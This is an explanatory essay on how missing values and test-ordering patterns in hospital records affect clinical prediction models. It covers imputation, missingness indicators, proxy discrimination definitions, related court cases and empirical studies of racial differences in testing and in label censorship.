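They showed that a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited training data can match this prediction using the filled data alone. This is true for almost every smooth rule for filling the gaps, however crude, and whether the data are MCAR, MAR or MNAR.

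The proof is geometric. If each record has only two features, age and lactate, each patient can be plotted as a point on a plane. Patients with both values are scattered across the plane. If 1.8 replaces every missing lactate, the patients without a lactate result lie on one horizontal line. If the replacement value depends on age, they lie on a curve. When both features vary continuously, a patient with two measured values has zero probability of landing exactly on that line or curve, so a point's position shows whether lactate was missing. Patients with missing ages lie on a different line, and the two lines cross at a single point. With more features the lines become surfaces, but the argument is the same. The model can learn one rule for each surface and another for the space around them.

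The word "almost" excludes rules for filling gaps that make two different patterns of gaps look the same. For example, an analyst might have blood pressure readings from both arms and replace a missing reading with the one from the other arm. The record then has two equal readings whichever one was missing, so the model can detect that a reading was missing but not which one.

The theorem also assumes that features are continuous and that the fill is a fixed function of the observed values. Many real features are not continuous. A missing answer to a yes/no question has to be filled with "yes" or "no", which looks like a real answer, so only other features could show that it was missing. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* proves that with a single discrete feature, in some cases every possible fill makes a fair classifier less accurate, because the fill erases the fact that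 the value was missing, which helped to predict the label.

No real model has unlimited data either. After filling, the best prediction may jump at the surfaces where the filled records lie, which makes it hard to learn. Le Morvan and colleagues simulated 100,000 training records with 50 features and removed half of the values. When the data were MNAR, giving neural networks the mask as well as the filled values markedly improved their predictions, so the networks had not recovered everything useful in the mask from the filled values alone. A particular model may recover much less than the theorem shows is possible in principle.

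Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that missingness indicators generally improved predictions even when values were missing completely at random (MCAR), meaning that their absence had nothing to do with the outcome. They suggest that an indicator lets the model treat a filled-in value differently from a real one. A model may therefore use indicators for this reason alone.

### Random draws

Filling gaps with random draws can hide the mask better than a fixed rule. Suppose the analyst fills each missing lactate by picking at random from the recorded results of patients whose other features, O, are the same. Filled and real values then have the same distribution among similar patients, which means that:

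P(M = 1 | filled or real value, O) = P(M = 1 | O)

The number in the lactate column no longer indicates whether it was measured or filled in. In the example of 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recorded results were above 2.0. Random draws that ignored other features would put about 150 of the 600 blanks above 2.0 and 450 at or below it. Patients with blanks would then make up 60% of those on each side of 2.0. If the blanks were filled with the average instead, all 600 would have the same value.

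Hiding the mask this way also mixes real results with filled-in ones, which weakens the link between high lactate and death. About 250 patients would now appear to have high lactate, of whom about 33 (13%) died, compared with 30% of those whose measured lactate was high. Le Morvan and Varoquaux leave open whether random draws lead to better or worse predictions than fixed fills in practice.

The draws must also come from similar patients. If a five-year-old's missing weight is drawn from a pool that includes adults, the filled-in weight may be 80 kg, and the mismatch with age reveals the gap. Statisticians often draw several values for each gap to reflect uncertainty. If the model sees the resulting copies of a record side by side, it can detect the gaps because only the filled values differ between copies. The formula also still has P(M = 1 | O) on its right-hand side, so random draws do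 nothing about a visit count, or any other feature, that predicts which values are missing.

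## When using a gap amounts to using a protected trait

A model uses a gap in place of race or sex when the gap changes the prediction only because it makes the patient more likely to belong to a particular group. A gap can also be informative for reasons that apply equally in every group. If doctors skip a lactate test for patients who look well, for example, a missing result can lower a patient's predicted risk whatever their race or sex. If the model were also given each patient's group, the gap would stop affecting the prediction in the first case but not in the second.

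### Why a gap predicts an outcome

Suppose a model knows only whether one value is missing (M = 1) or present (M = 0). The best score it can give is the share of such people who have the outcome. That share splits by group:

P(Y = 1 | M = m) = Σ_a P(Y = 1 | M = m, A = a) × P(A = a | M = m)

The factor P(Y = 1 | M = m, A = a) is the risk among members of group a with missingness status m. If this risk differs between people with and without the value, the gap helps to predict the outcome even within a group. The factor P(A = a | M = m) is the share of people with status m who belong to group a. If this share differs between people with and without the value, the gap helps to predict group membership. A difference in either factor can give people with a gap a different score from everyone else.

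Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from each of two groups. It tests 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, and its choice of whom to test is unrelated to who is ill. Of the 700 untested patients, 500 (71%) belong to group 2, compared with 500 of the 1,300 tested patients (38%). A patient with no test result is therefore more likely to belong to group 2. Whether that affects a model's scores depends on how common the illness is and how the hospital records it.

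If 20% of each group is ill, then 20% of untested patients and 20% of tested patients are ill. An accurate model doesn't use the gap, because a patient's group wouldn't help predict illness.

Now suppose that 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are ill. The untested patients include 20 sick people from group 1 and 150 from group 2, or 170 of 700 (24.3%). Among tested patients, 230 of 1,300 are ill (17.7%). The model scores untested patients as riskier, although within each group they are as likely to be ill as tested patients. If the model also receives each patient's group, it gives everyone in group 1 a score of 10% and everyone in group 2 a score of 30%, whether or not they were tested.

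Finally, suppose that 20% of each group is ill but the hospital records the illness only in patients it tests, as can happen with real hospital labels. Every untested patient is labeled "no", so the model gives untested patients a score of zero and tested patients a score of 20%. If the hospital treats everyone who scores above zero, it misses 40 of the 200 sick people in group 1 (20%) and 100 of the 200 in group 2 (50%). Adding group as an input doesn't change the scores, because they are already zero for untested patients and 20% for tested patients in both groups. The hospital also can't detect the problem from the recorded labels, because every recorded case is a tested patient and all tested patients are treated, so the measured false negative rate is zero for both groups.

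| Hospital | Score if untested | Score if tested | Scores once the model knows the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates (20% ill in both groups) | 20% | 20% | Unchanged |
| Unequal rates (10% and 30% ill) | 24.3% | 17.7% | 10% in group 1, 30% in group 2 |
| Unrecorded illness (20% ill in both, recorded only if tested) | 0% | 20% | Unchanged |

A causal graph shows why group matters in only one of these hospitals. In the hospital with unequal rates, the gap and the illness are linked only because group affects both, so holding group fixed removes the link. In the hospital with unrecorded illness, the test directly affects the label, and that link remains when group is held fixed.

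### When both reasons apply

In real records, a gap can predict the outcome both within groups and through group. Jeanselme and colleagues cite medical studies in which the presence of a test was more closely related to the outcome than its result was, and another suggesting that missing laboratory tests correspond to healthy results. Links like these could exist within every group. To see how they combine with differences between groups, suppose that doctors at the hospital with unequal rates are slightly better than chance at choosing whom to test:

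| | Ill, among tested patients | Ill, among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 88 of 800 (11%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Group 2 | 160 of 500 (32%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| Both groups | 248 of 1,300 (19.1%) | 152 of 700 (21.7%) |

Untested patients are healthier than tested patients in each group, but a model without group data scores them as riskier. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because most untested patients belong to the group with more illness.

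It is possible to work out how much each reason contributes. Write r_a for the risk in group a and s_a for the group's share of patients. Let Δ mean the figure for untested patients minus the figure for tested patients, and let a bar mean the average of the two. Then:

difference in scores = Σ_a Δr_a × s̄_a + Σ_a r̄_a × Δs_a

The first sum, which covers differences within groups, is −4.5 percentage points, and the second, which covers the link through group, is +7.1 points. They add up to the 2.6-point difference in the table.

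The size of a gap's effect therefore doesn't reliably show whether the gap stands in for a trait. If the two sums canceled, the gap would not affect the model's output, and the developer might conclude that it had nothing to do with group. But if group were added as an input, the gap would affect the output.

### Definitions of proxy discrimination

Most people who write about proxy discrimination condemn it, but they don't agree on what it is. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the definitions that other researchers have used and breaks them down into relationships between the proxy, the protected trait and the model's output. The three hospitals show how much the choice of definition matters.

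The loosest definition counts any variable that correlates with a protected trait as a proxy for it. By this standard, the missing test is a proxy in all three hospitals, including the one where an accurate model would ignore it. Tschantz objects that almost any interesting variable correlates at least weakly with race. For example, a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia.

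Whether a feature correlates with a trait also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to a trait worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. Gaps are prone to such changes because they depend on local habits. If one hospital tests group 1 more often and another tests group 2 more often, a missing test could indicate a patient's group within each hospital but not in their combined records.

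Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) set a stricter standard, which requires the proxy and the trait to predict each other. Tschantz illustrates it with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. The locker room a person uses is a proxy for sex, but their locker number isn't, because you can work out their sex from the number but not the number from their sex. In its exact form, this definition would cover a gap only if the value were missing for everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A relaxed version measures the strength of the association instead. In the three hospitals, knowing whether a patient had the test removes about 7% of the uncertainty about group (measured as entropy), so whether the gap counts as a proxy depends on the threshold chosen.

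Datta and colleagues also require the proxy to influence the model's output. Under their definition, the hospital with equal rates does not use a proxy, but the other two do. The definition works well for masks because the proxy can be something the model computes from several inputs. The number of blanks, for example, can be a proxy if it predicts group well, even if no single blank does.

Testing for influence is difficult because making a value missing can change two inputs at once. In the linear model of hospital deaths whose analyst filled blanks with the average lactate, each blank added 0.9 to the score through the filled value and subtracted 0.5 through the indicator. Datta and colleagues change one input and hold the others fixed, so switching the indicator on lowers the score by 0.5. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) also let inputs that depend on the altered one change.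 Under their approach, deleting a measured lactate of 0.8 does not change the score, because lactate contributes 0.4 whether it is measured or missing.

The two approaches can also disagree in the opposite direction. A decision tree with no indicators might learn that a lactate of exactly 1.8137 means the value was missing and had been filled in. Only an approach that lets the filled value change would detect that the tree uses the gap, because there is no indicator to switch on.

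Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define a variable as a proxy if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link to the protected trait. Tschantz derives two conditions for identifying the clearest cases. Holding the trait fixed should remove the link between the variable and the outcome, but holding the variable fixed should not remove the link between the trait and the outcome. In the hospital with unequal rates, the missing test meets both conditions. It is unrelated to illness within each group, and among tested patients, group 2 is still three times as likely to be ill. In the hospital with unrecorded illness, the missing test fails the first condition because it predicts the label just as well within each group.

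This test can miss cases where the gap's usefulness comes only partly from the trait. When doctors choose whom to test slightly better than chance, the gap still predicts illness within each group, so the test doesn't flag it, even though the gap's link to illness through group adds 7.1 points to the scores of untested patients. The definition covers such cases because it requires only part of the usefulness to come from the trait.

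Prince and Schwarcz also recognize an intentional form, in which someone makes a model use a variable because it tracks the trait. On this view, the hospital with equal rates could still be at fault. If a manager who wanted to favour group 1 wrote a rule that moved untested patients down the waiting list, the rule would favour that group even though it predicted nothing about illness.

Another approach is to compare how a model uses the variable with and without the trait as an input. The idea goes back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. In the case with unequal rates, a missing test raises the score by 6.6 points when the group isn't an input and has no effect when it is, so the gap was a proxy. In the case with unrecorded illness, a missing test lowers the score by 20 points either way. Tschantz warns that the comparison can mislead if the training method spreads weight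 across similar inputs. Ridge regression, a common example, splits the weight equally between two equally good, perfectly correlated predictors. Adding either one therefore halves the weight on the other, so the comparison can't show which is the proxy. This could easily happen in a mask, because tests that share a blood sample go missing together.

Other definitions also depend on the result. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has a policy of bringing some kinds of cases only if final decisions differ between groups. In the hospital with equal rates, the average score is 20% for both groups. With unequal rates, it is 19.0% for group 1 and 21.0% for group 2. With unrecorded illness, the averages are 16% and 10%, although the groups are equally ill.

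| Definition | Equal rates | Unequal rates | Unrecorded illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap correlates with group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gap and group determine each other exactly | No | No | No |
| The gap correlates with group and influences the score | No | Yes | Yes |
| The gap is useful because of its link to group | No | Yes | No |
| The gap influences the score and average scores differ by group | No | Yes | Yes |

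Tschantz concludes that no combination of these relationships is clearly necessary and sufficient, and that the term fits better as more of them hold. For gaps, though, Prince and Schwarcz's definition seems closest to what people mean by using one thing in place of another. It is the only definition in the table that distinguishes gaps that matter because of group membership from gaps that matter for other reasons.

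This test is not a complete test of fairness. The model at the hospital with unrecorded illness passes it, yet misses half of the sick people in group 2. The harm comes from unequal testing combined with a faulty label, so removing every trace of group from the model's reasoning wouldn't help.

The arguments for prohibiting proxy discrimination divide similarly. Some legal scholars hold that a company must not do indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly. This objection concerns how the model reaches its decisions, and it applies to the hospital with unequal rates. Others object that proxies produce the outcomes the law was meant to prevent. That argument depends on who ends up worse off, and it applies at least as strongly to unrecorded illness.

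Alexander and Cole (1997) are less sure that accurate proxies are wrong. They think the law forbids even accurate generalizations about race partly because open use of race reinforces hostile attitudes, which a proxy cannot do if nobody has noticed it. They admit this defence is unstable, because somebody will eventually notice. It is also a poor defence of a gap like the one in the hospital with unequal rates, where the individual scores are far from accurate. An untested patient in group 1 has a 10% risk and a score of 24.3%, while a tested patient in group 2 has a 30% risk and a score of 17.7%.

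### What courts have counted as a proxy for race

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the search for a technical definition is misguided because no formal property makes a variable a proxy for race. On this view, singling out some variables correlated with race and not others is a political and moral choice. As support, the article cites inconsistent American court decisions.

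In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the US Supreme Court held that Hawaii had used ancestry as a proxy for race by opening an election only to descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778. The court accepted that ancestry and race didn't match exactly. Justice Clarence Thomas has since taken a much narrower view, reasoning that laws passed after the Civil War to help "freedmen" were race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been slaves.

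*Williams v. Dart* concerned a sheriff in Chicago's Cook County who kept people in jail after judges had granted them bail. He held more than 80 people this way, four in five of them Black. The appeals court accepted neighbourhood as a plausible proxy for race, given the city's segregation, and arrest history as another, given allegations that the city's police disproportionately arrested Black people. It didn't reach the same conclusion about pending criminal charges, although researchers have documented racial disparities in those too.

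In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, a company withdrew a job offer from a Black woman who refused to cut off her locs. A different appeals court ruled for the company, reasoning that a hairstyle, unlike hair texture, can be changed.

These lines of reasoning would give different answers about a missing test. A court that required an unchangeable characteristic would not count a missing blood test as a proxy, because anyone can have one, and a court that followed Thomas would not either, because half of group 2 did have the test. The reasoning in the bail case might count it if the hospital had a history of turning group 2 away, but perhaps not if those patients preferred a clinic whose results never reached the hospital. The numbers in the three hospitals are the same whichever history is true. This supports the article's claim that a formula alone can't determine whether a gap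 is a proxy, although a formula can still show whether the gap affects scores through group or in some other way.

Using a gap may be lawful even if it disadvantages one group. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can defend a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group by showing that the practice is a business necessity. Several scholars whom Tschantz cites expect this defence to protect most machine-learning models, because their inputs predict the outcome the employer cares about. That argument is weaker in a case like the hospital with unrecorded illness, where a missing test predicts the recorded label extremely well only because the hospital never records illness in people it doesn't test. A defence based on that correlation would treat a fault in the label as evidence for the model.

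*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* also criticizes a statistical method meant to avoid the problem of definition. The developer trains a model with race as an input, so that other features don't absorb its effect, and then gives everyone the same average value for race when making predictions. In the hospital with unequal rates, this would give everyone a score of 20%, whether or not they had the test, but where illness goes unrecorded, it would not change the scores.

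The article objects that the method treats race as separate from its proxies, even though officials have historically used features such as ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide what race someone was. This objection is serious when the proxy is ancestry, but it seems weaker when the proxy is a missing blood test, which officials have not used to define race.

### How much records reveal about race

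If a mask predicts illness only through group, its effect is limited by how well it predicts group. In the hospital with unequal rates, the groups' true rates of illness differ by 20 points but their average scores differ by only 2, so the model reproduces a tenth of the difference. This fraction equals the squared correlation between the gap and group. For a whole mask, it equals the share of the variation in group that the mask explains.

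Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested how well health records predict race, using data from 5,178,620 American primary-care patients who had self-reported it. Their first model used only names and addresses, converted into probabilities using census and mortgage data. They then added demographic details, habits, insurance and visits, vital signs, and finally diagnoses and procedures, for a total of 1,232 features. Some of these features marked whether data was missing. Gaps were common. For example, fewer than 10% of patients had any immunization records.

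The extra features helped only slightly overall, but they helped more for some groups:

| | Names and addresses only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, averaged over six racial and ethnic groups | 0.893 | 0.907 |
| White patients correctly identified | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Asian patients correctly identified | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| Black patients correctly identified | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native patients correctly identified | 3.7% | 7.3% |

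For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up less than half a percent of the sample, the share correctly identified almost doubled. When the model placed someone in this group, it was right 75% of the time with names and addresses alone and 87% of the time with all the features. The largest increase in the share identified came from adding insurance plans and the number of visits each year. Like gaps in the data, these features reflect people's contact with the health system, but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the missingness indicators separately.

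Cheng and colleagues conclude that concerns about redundant encodings may not apply in every setting. They point out that the standard argument assumes each feature provides independent information about race. The calculation in which fifty blanks identify a person's group 80% of the time makes the same assumption, and their results suggest that real health records are far from meeting it. The finding is more striking because they chose many of the diagnosis codes because those codes were associated with race.

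However, most clinical models don't receive names or addresses, so they could learn race only from the rest of the record. Cheng and colleagues also tried predicting race from that information alone. Predictions improved as they added features but never became as good as those from names and addresses. Names and addresses predict race well, so a model could do worse than they do and still learn a good deal about race.

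Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, trained a neural network to predict race and ethnicity from the medical records of more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York. The network used age, gender and about 15,000 yes/no entries, most of them codes for diseases and procedures, but no names or addresses. It placed 66.8% of patients in the correct one of four racial and ethnic categories, while always guessing the largest category would have been right 53.2% of the time. The average AUC was 0.833.

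Patterns of care seem to have contributed to this, since seven of the ten most predictive codes recorded examinations, screening or counselling, such as a mammogram or a routine check-up. The other three recorded conditions or symptoms (high blood pressure, abdominal pain and lower back pain). A "no" for a mammogram means that the record shows no screening, so it is much like a gap, but a "no" for high blood pressure may mean that the patient is healthy or has never had a reading. Kim and colleagues didn't separate the effect of absent codes from that of recorded ones.

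They deleted some entries at random to imitate incomplete records. With 30% removed, the average AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.800. Gaps made at random can't add information about race, so this test doesn't show how much the gaps already in the records revealed.

A study of intensive care patients comes closer to separating recorded values from patterns of measurement. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. They tried to predict race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation over the first 24 hours, and their best model had an AUC of 0.74. Much of the information seems to have come from pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen, because skin colour can affect their readings. The AUC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing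 rate and oximeter readings, and fell to 0.60 when measurements from an arterial line replaced the oximeter readings.

When the model was given only how often staff had measured each vital sign, its AUC was 0.57. Velichkovska and colleagues take this to mean that care practices made no significant contribution. A weak signal seems more likely than none, because 0.57 is more than three standard deviations above the 0.5 expected from guessing, based on how much the result varied between test samples. For comparison, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports an AUC of 0.55 for predicting race from body-mass index alone, and 0.81 from mammogram images.

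A signal this weak could have only a small effect as a stand-in for race. If the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.57 means that measurement frequency explains less than 2% of the variation in group membership. A model that used it purely as a stand-in for race would reproduce less than 2% of any difference in risk between Black and White patients. With an AUC of 0.74, it would reproduce about 17%.

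Other gaps probably carry a stronger signal. Velichkovska and colleagues included only patients with at least two measurements of every vital sign, and nobody in the final sample had missing data, so they tested how often staff measured something, not whether they measured it at all. The researchers also acknowledge that intensive care staff check vital signs routinely, which leaves little room for their judgment to differ by race. Matching patients by diagnosis and severity would also have removed some differences in testing.

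A more direct check would use only the mask for tests that doctors order at their own discretion, such as lactate, and measure how well it predicts group. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) and *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* instead examine how testing or measurement differs between groups of hospital patients. For a single test, a difference in testing rates is enough to calculate what a gap reveals about group, as in the invented hospital. For a whole mask, the calculation also requires data on which tests tend to be missing together.

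## Hospital records

Hospital records give strong evidence that knowing which tests are missing can improve a model's predictions. Testing also differs between groups, but for common blood tests the differences are small and not always in the same direction.

### Testing as a sign of illness

Doctors usually order a test for a reason, so the fact that it was ordered can predict a patient's future even if nobody looks at the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how often this happens for 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals in 2005–06. For each test, they noted only whether the patient had it during that year, then checked whether the patient was alive three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, whether a patient had the test predicted survival for 233 of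 the 272 tests (86%).

A missing test was linked to survival for some tests and to death for others. For 211 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest links. For the other 22, including tests for cholesterol and prostate cancer, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. Doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered the cholesterol and prostate cancer tests at routine check-ups.

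The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing as predictors of survival. Timing meant the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient last had the same test. Either one improved predictions for 174 tests, and for 118 of these (68%) timing was the better predictor. For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people who seem well. Many of the 4 am patients were inpatients, but that explained only part of the difference.

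Only the first comparison concerns missing tests, because everyone in the second had the test. The models were deliberately simple, each using a single test with the patient's age, sex and race, so a model that also had the patient's diagnoses might gain less from knowing about the order. But since the models already included race and sex, most of these orders must carry information beyond those traits.

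Sicker patients tend to have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Those whom doctors had rated severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated healthy.

The Korean company AITRICS relies on this pattern in an early-warning model for hospital wards, VC-MAES. The model predicts whether a patient will have a cardiac arrest, die or unexpectedly need intensive care in the next six hours. It requires the patient's age and five vital signs, such as heart rate, and uses up to 13 other measurements if staff have taken them. If a patient has never had a particular test, the model fills in a normal result.

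*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,039 ward admissions at a Korean hospital. More than 80% of patients who stayed stable had no lactate result, compared with 7% of those who deteriorated. To isolate the effect of ordering, the researchers trained two experimental models. One used only age and vital signs and had an AUC of 0.831. The other also used a yes-or-no input for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, and its AUC was 0.849. Neither model received any test results, so this modest gain must come from the ordering.

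The researchers also replaced the normal values that VC-MAES assumes for missing tests with estimates of what those tests might have shown. Its AUC fell from 0.918 to about 0.88 with one method and to 0.827 with another. They suggest that the estimates hid the information in doctors' choices of which tests to order. That is plausible, but AITRICS designed the model to work with normal values, so any replacement might have made it do worse.

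A companion study, *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2025), tested the same model on 24,359 admissions at another Korean hospital, where doctors ordered tests as they normally would. Patients with less chronic illness had more missing results. For example, 27% of them had no result for creatinine, a test of kidney function, compared with 14% of the sicker patients. The model's AUC was still almost the same, at 0.85 for the healthier group and 0.86 for the sicker one. The researchers, some of whom work for AITRICS, conclude that the reasons results are missing matter more than the amount of data, and that doctors needn't order extra tests to help the model.

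The second conclusion has better support than the first. Every patient had a full set of vital signs, and in the earlier study VC-MAES had an AUC of 0.896 even when researchers withheld all laboratory results. It may have worked equally well in both groups because it depends mainly on vital signs. The comparison was also between levels of illness, so it doesn't show whether the model works equally well across groups such as men and women.

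### Differences in testing between groups

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang et al.) provides the clearest comparison of testing by race, using emergency department records from one hospital in Boston and another in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients' visits included a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the typical White patient was nine years older, and nurses had rated White patients' cases as slightly more urgent.

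To account for this, the researchers paired each Black patient's visit with a visit to the same hospital by a White patient with the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. They dropped any visit without a match, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan, half from each group.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
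|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

White patients were more likely to have a blood count, a metabolic panel (which checks blood sugar, salts and kidney function) and a blood culture (which looks for bacteria). Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage. For three other tests, no difference between the groups was statistically significant at both hospitals.

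Matching removed most of the difference in blood counts. The remaining differences are unlikely to be chance, since they are so similar at two hospitals in different states. Their cause is unknown. The results were similar when the researchers matched patients without the urgency score, which nurses might assign differently by race. Even after matching, doctors admitted more of the White patients to hospital, which explained part of the difference in testing.

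Differences this small are weak evidence of a patient's race. In the matched Boston visits, 38.7% of Black patients and 37.0% of White patients had no blood count, so a patient without one has a 51% chance of being Black, compared with 50% for any patient. A deployed model would be used on unmatched patients, and before matching, Black patients made up 27% of the Boston visits and 33% of those without a blood count. That difference explains less than 1% of the variation in group membership. By the rule in the previous section, a model that used a missing blood count purely as a stand-in for race would reproduce less than 1% of any difference in risk between the two groups.

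A combination of tests could reveal more about a patient's race than any single test. A patient with a blood count but no troponin test is probably slightly more likely to be White than either fact alone would suggest. The published rates don't show how much such combinations add.

Lactate testing differed even less between groups. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the same Boston hospital. After adjusting for severity of illness and other factors, the odds of a lactate test on the first day were 19% higher for Black patients than for White patients. There was no clear difference for Asian or Hispanic patients, for women or for people with limited English. After the first day, staff repeated the test 6% less often for women than for men. Guidelines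 treat lactate as a key test in severe sepsis, so doctors may have less discretion over ordering it than they have over testing in an emergency department.

MIMIC-III, an older collection of intensive care records, shows that a group can be tested less often without having more blanks. Jeanselme and colleagues counted laboratory orders for 36,296 adults on their first day. Women, Black patients and publicly insured patients averaged 5.2 to 5.7 orders, while their comparison groups averaged 5.9 to 6.1. But every group had results for about 41 of the 67 possible tests, so their missingness masks had almost the same number of blanks. Staff repeated tests less often for the groups with fewer orders. A model that uses each patient's latest results would therefore use slightly older results for women, Black patients and the publicly insured.

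A blank can mean different things in different settings. In the same records, patients who had died by the eighth day had more first-day orders than survivors (7.6 compared with 5.7) but fewer different tests (37 compared with 41). More blanks went with a higher risk of death here, but with a lower risk on the Korean wards.

Family history has much larger gaps. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients aged 25 to 60 at two health systems, one based in Utah and one in New York. The table shows the share of patients whose record had any information about cancer in the family.

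| Patients | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 34% |
| Black | 17% | 24% |
| Women | 43% | 35% |
| Men | 31% | 23% |
| English-speaking | 40% | 31% |
| Spanish-speaking | 18% | 15% |

Some of these blanks may mean that no relative had cancer, but that can't explain all of them. In Utah, 71% of White patients had a family history of any kind on record, compared with 54% of Black patients. The same pattern appeared both among patients who had had cancer and among those who hadn't.

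These gaps can affect an algorithm that searches family histories for people who should see a genetics specialist about inherited cancer. It requires a record of which relative had cancer, what kind, and at what age it began. Without this information, the algorithm can't select the patient, however strong the family history. The gaps can therefore exclude more Black and Spanish-speaking patients even if no model learns to treat missing data as a sign of race or language. The researchers measured the gaps but not how many eligible patients the algorithm missed.

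### From an untested patient to a low risk score

Unequal testing can also distort a model that never receives the mask, because the training labels often come from tests. Many hospital models predict conditions that doctors confirm with a test, such as sepsis or a hospital-acquired infection. Developers commonly label untested patients as healthy, because training only on tested patients discards most of the data and may produce a model that works badly for untested patients.

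*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups. "Censorship" here means that an untested patient's condition is hidden. "Undertesting" is a difference in testing rates between patients with the same risk. The two can occur separately. Black patients had more troponin tests in the matched study, for instance, but doctors could still be undertesting them if their risk of heart damage is higher by a larger margin than their testing rate.

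Suppose that the features x include everything that affects a patient's risk of illness, and that group affects only who gets tested. If the developer labels every untested patient as healthy, then:

P(recorded case | x) = P(ill | x) × Σ_a P(tested | x, A = a) × P(A = a | x)

The last factor is the chance that a patient with these features belongs to group a. A model trained on the recorded labels will therefore give lower scores to patients whose features resemble those of the undertested group.

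Suppose a set of patients have symptoms that give them a 20% risk of infection, and half of them are from each group. Doctors test 90% of those in group 1 and 60% of those in group 2. If group can't be predicted at all from the features, the model gives all the patients a score of 15%. If group can be predicted perfectly, it gives those in group 1 a score of 18% and those in group 2 a score of 12%. Both scores are too low, but a hospital that investigates everyone who scores 15% or more would then investigate only group 1.

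When a label depends on a test that one group gets less often, a proxy for group helps the model predict the recorded label, even if group is unrelated to the true risk. The proxy could be any feature, including a missing value. If the group gets fewer tests of every kind, a patient with many missing results is less likely to get the test that defines the label, and the model can learn to give that patient a lower risk score.

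Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. A group that gets fewer tests has fewer recorded cases, so the model gives its members lower scores. Doctors who trust the scores then test the group even less, and the next model trains on the resulting records. The researchers support this warning with mathematics and simulations, but present no evidence that the loop has happened in a hospital.

Their results also show that unequal testing doesn't always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately. If the two groups have the same features and the same risk, the model can't tell them apart, so it treats them alike even if doctors undertest one of them. In simulations where one group had more high-risk patients, undertesting that group produced a clear gap in AUC. Undertesting the lower-risk group produced a gap of at most 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases,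 partly because it had few cases to miss.

A gap can also appear when an illness looks different in the two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. How doctors decide whom to test then matters more than how often they test. If they look for the symptoms typical of men, they may fail to test some of the women at highest risk, and the model learns to rank women's risk incorrectly.

In matched emergency visits in Boston, Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than White patients. If both groups have the same true rate of infection, and the same share of their cultures come back positive, the records will show roughly 8% fewer infections among Black patients. The shortfall would be smaller if the missing cultures were mostly for patients with the weakest signs of infection.

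*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) later proposed a correction. Chang and Wiens first train a model on tested patients, then replace the "healthy" labels of untested patients with the model's risk estimates. A second model estimates each patient's chance of being tested from the patient's features and group. They then retrain the first model so that its predicted risk, multiplied by the chance of a test, fits the recorded label, and repeat the process until the estimates settle. Among untested patients, those whom doctors would normally have tested get lower risk estimates than those whom doctors would rarely test.

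The finished model doesn't need the patient's group as an input. In simulations and in a sepsis task that combined real records with simulated labels, the method reduced the difference in performance between groups without lowering overall AUC.

The correction assumes that the record contains everything that affects both illness and testing. The finding about 4 am blood tests makes this doubtful, since doctors seem to order tests partly because of things they notice but don't write down. In that case, tested patients are sicker than untested patients with identical records, and a model built from tested patients will overestimate the risk of untested ones. The method also can't learn about patients whom doctors would never test.

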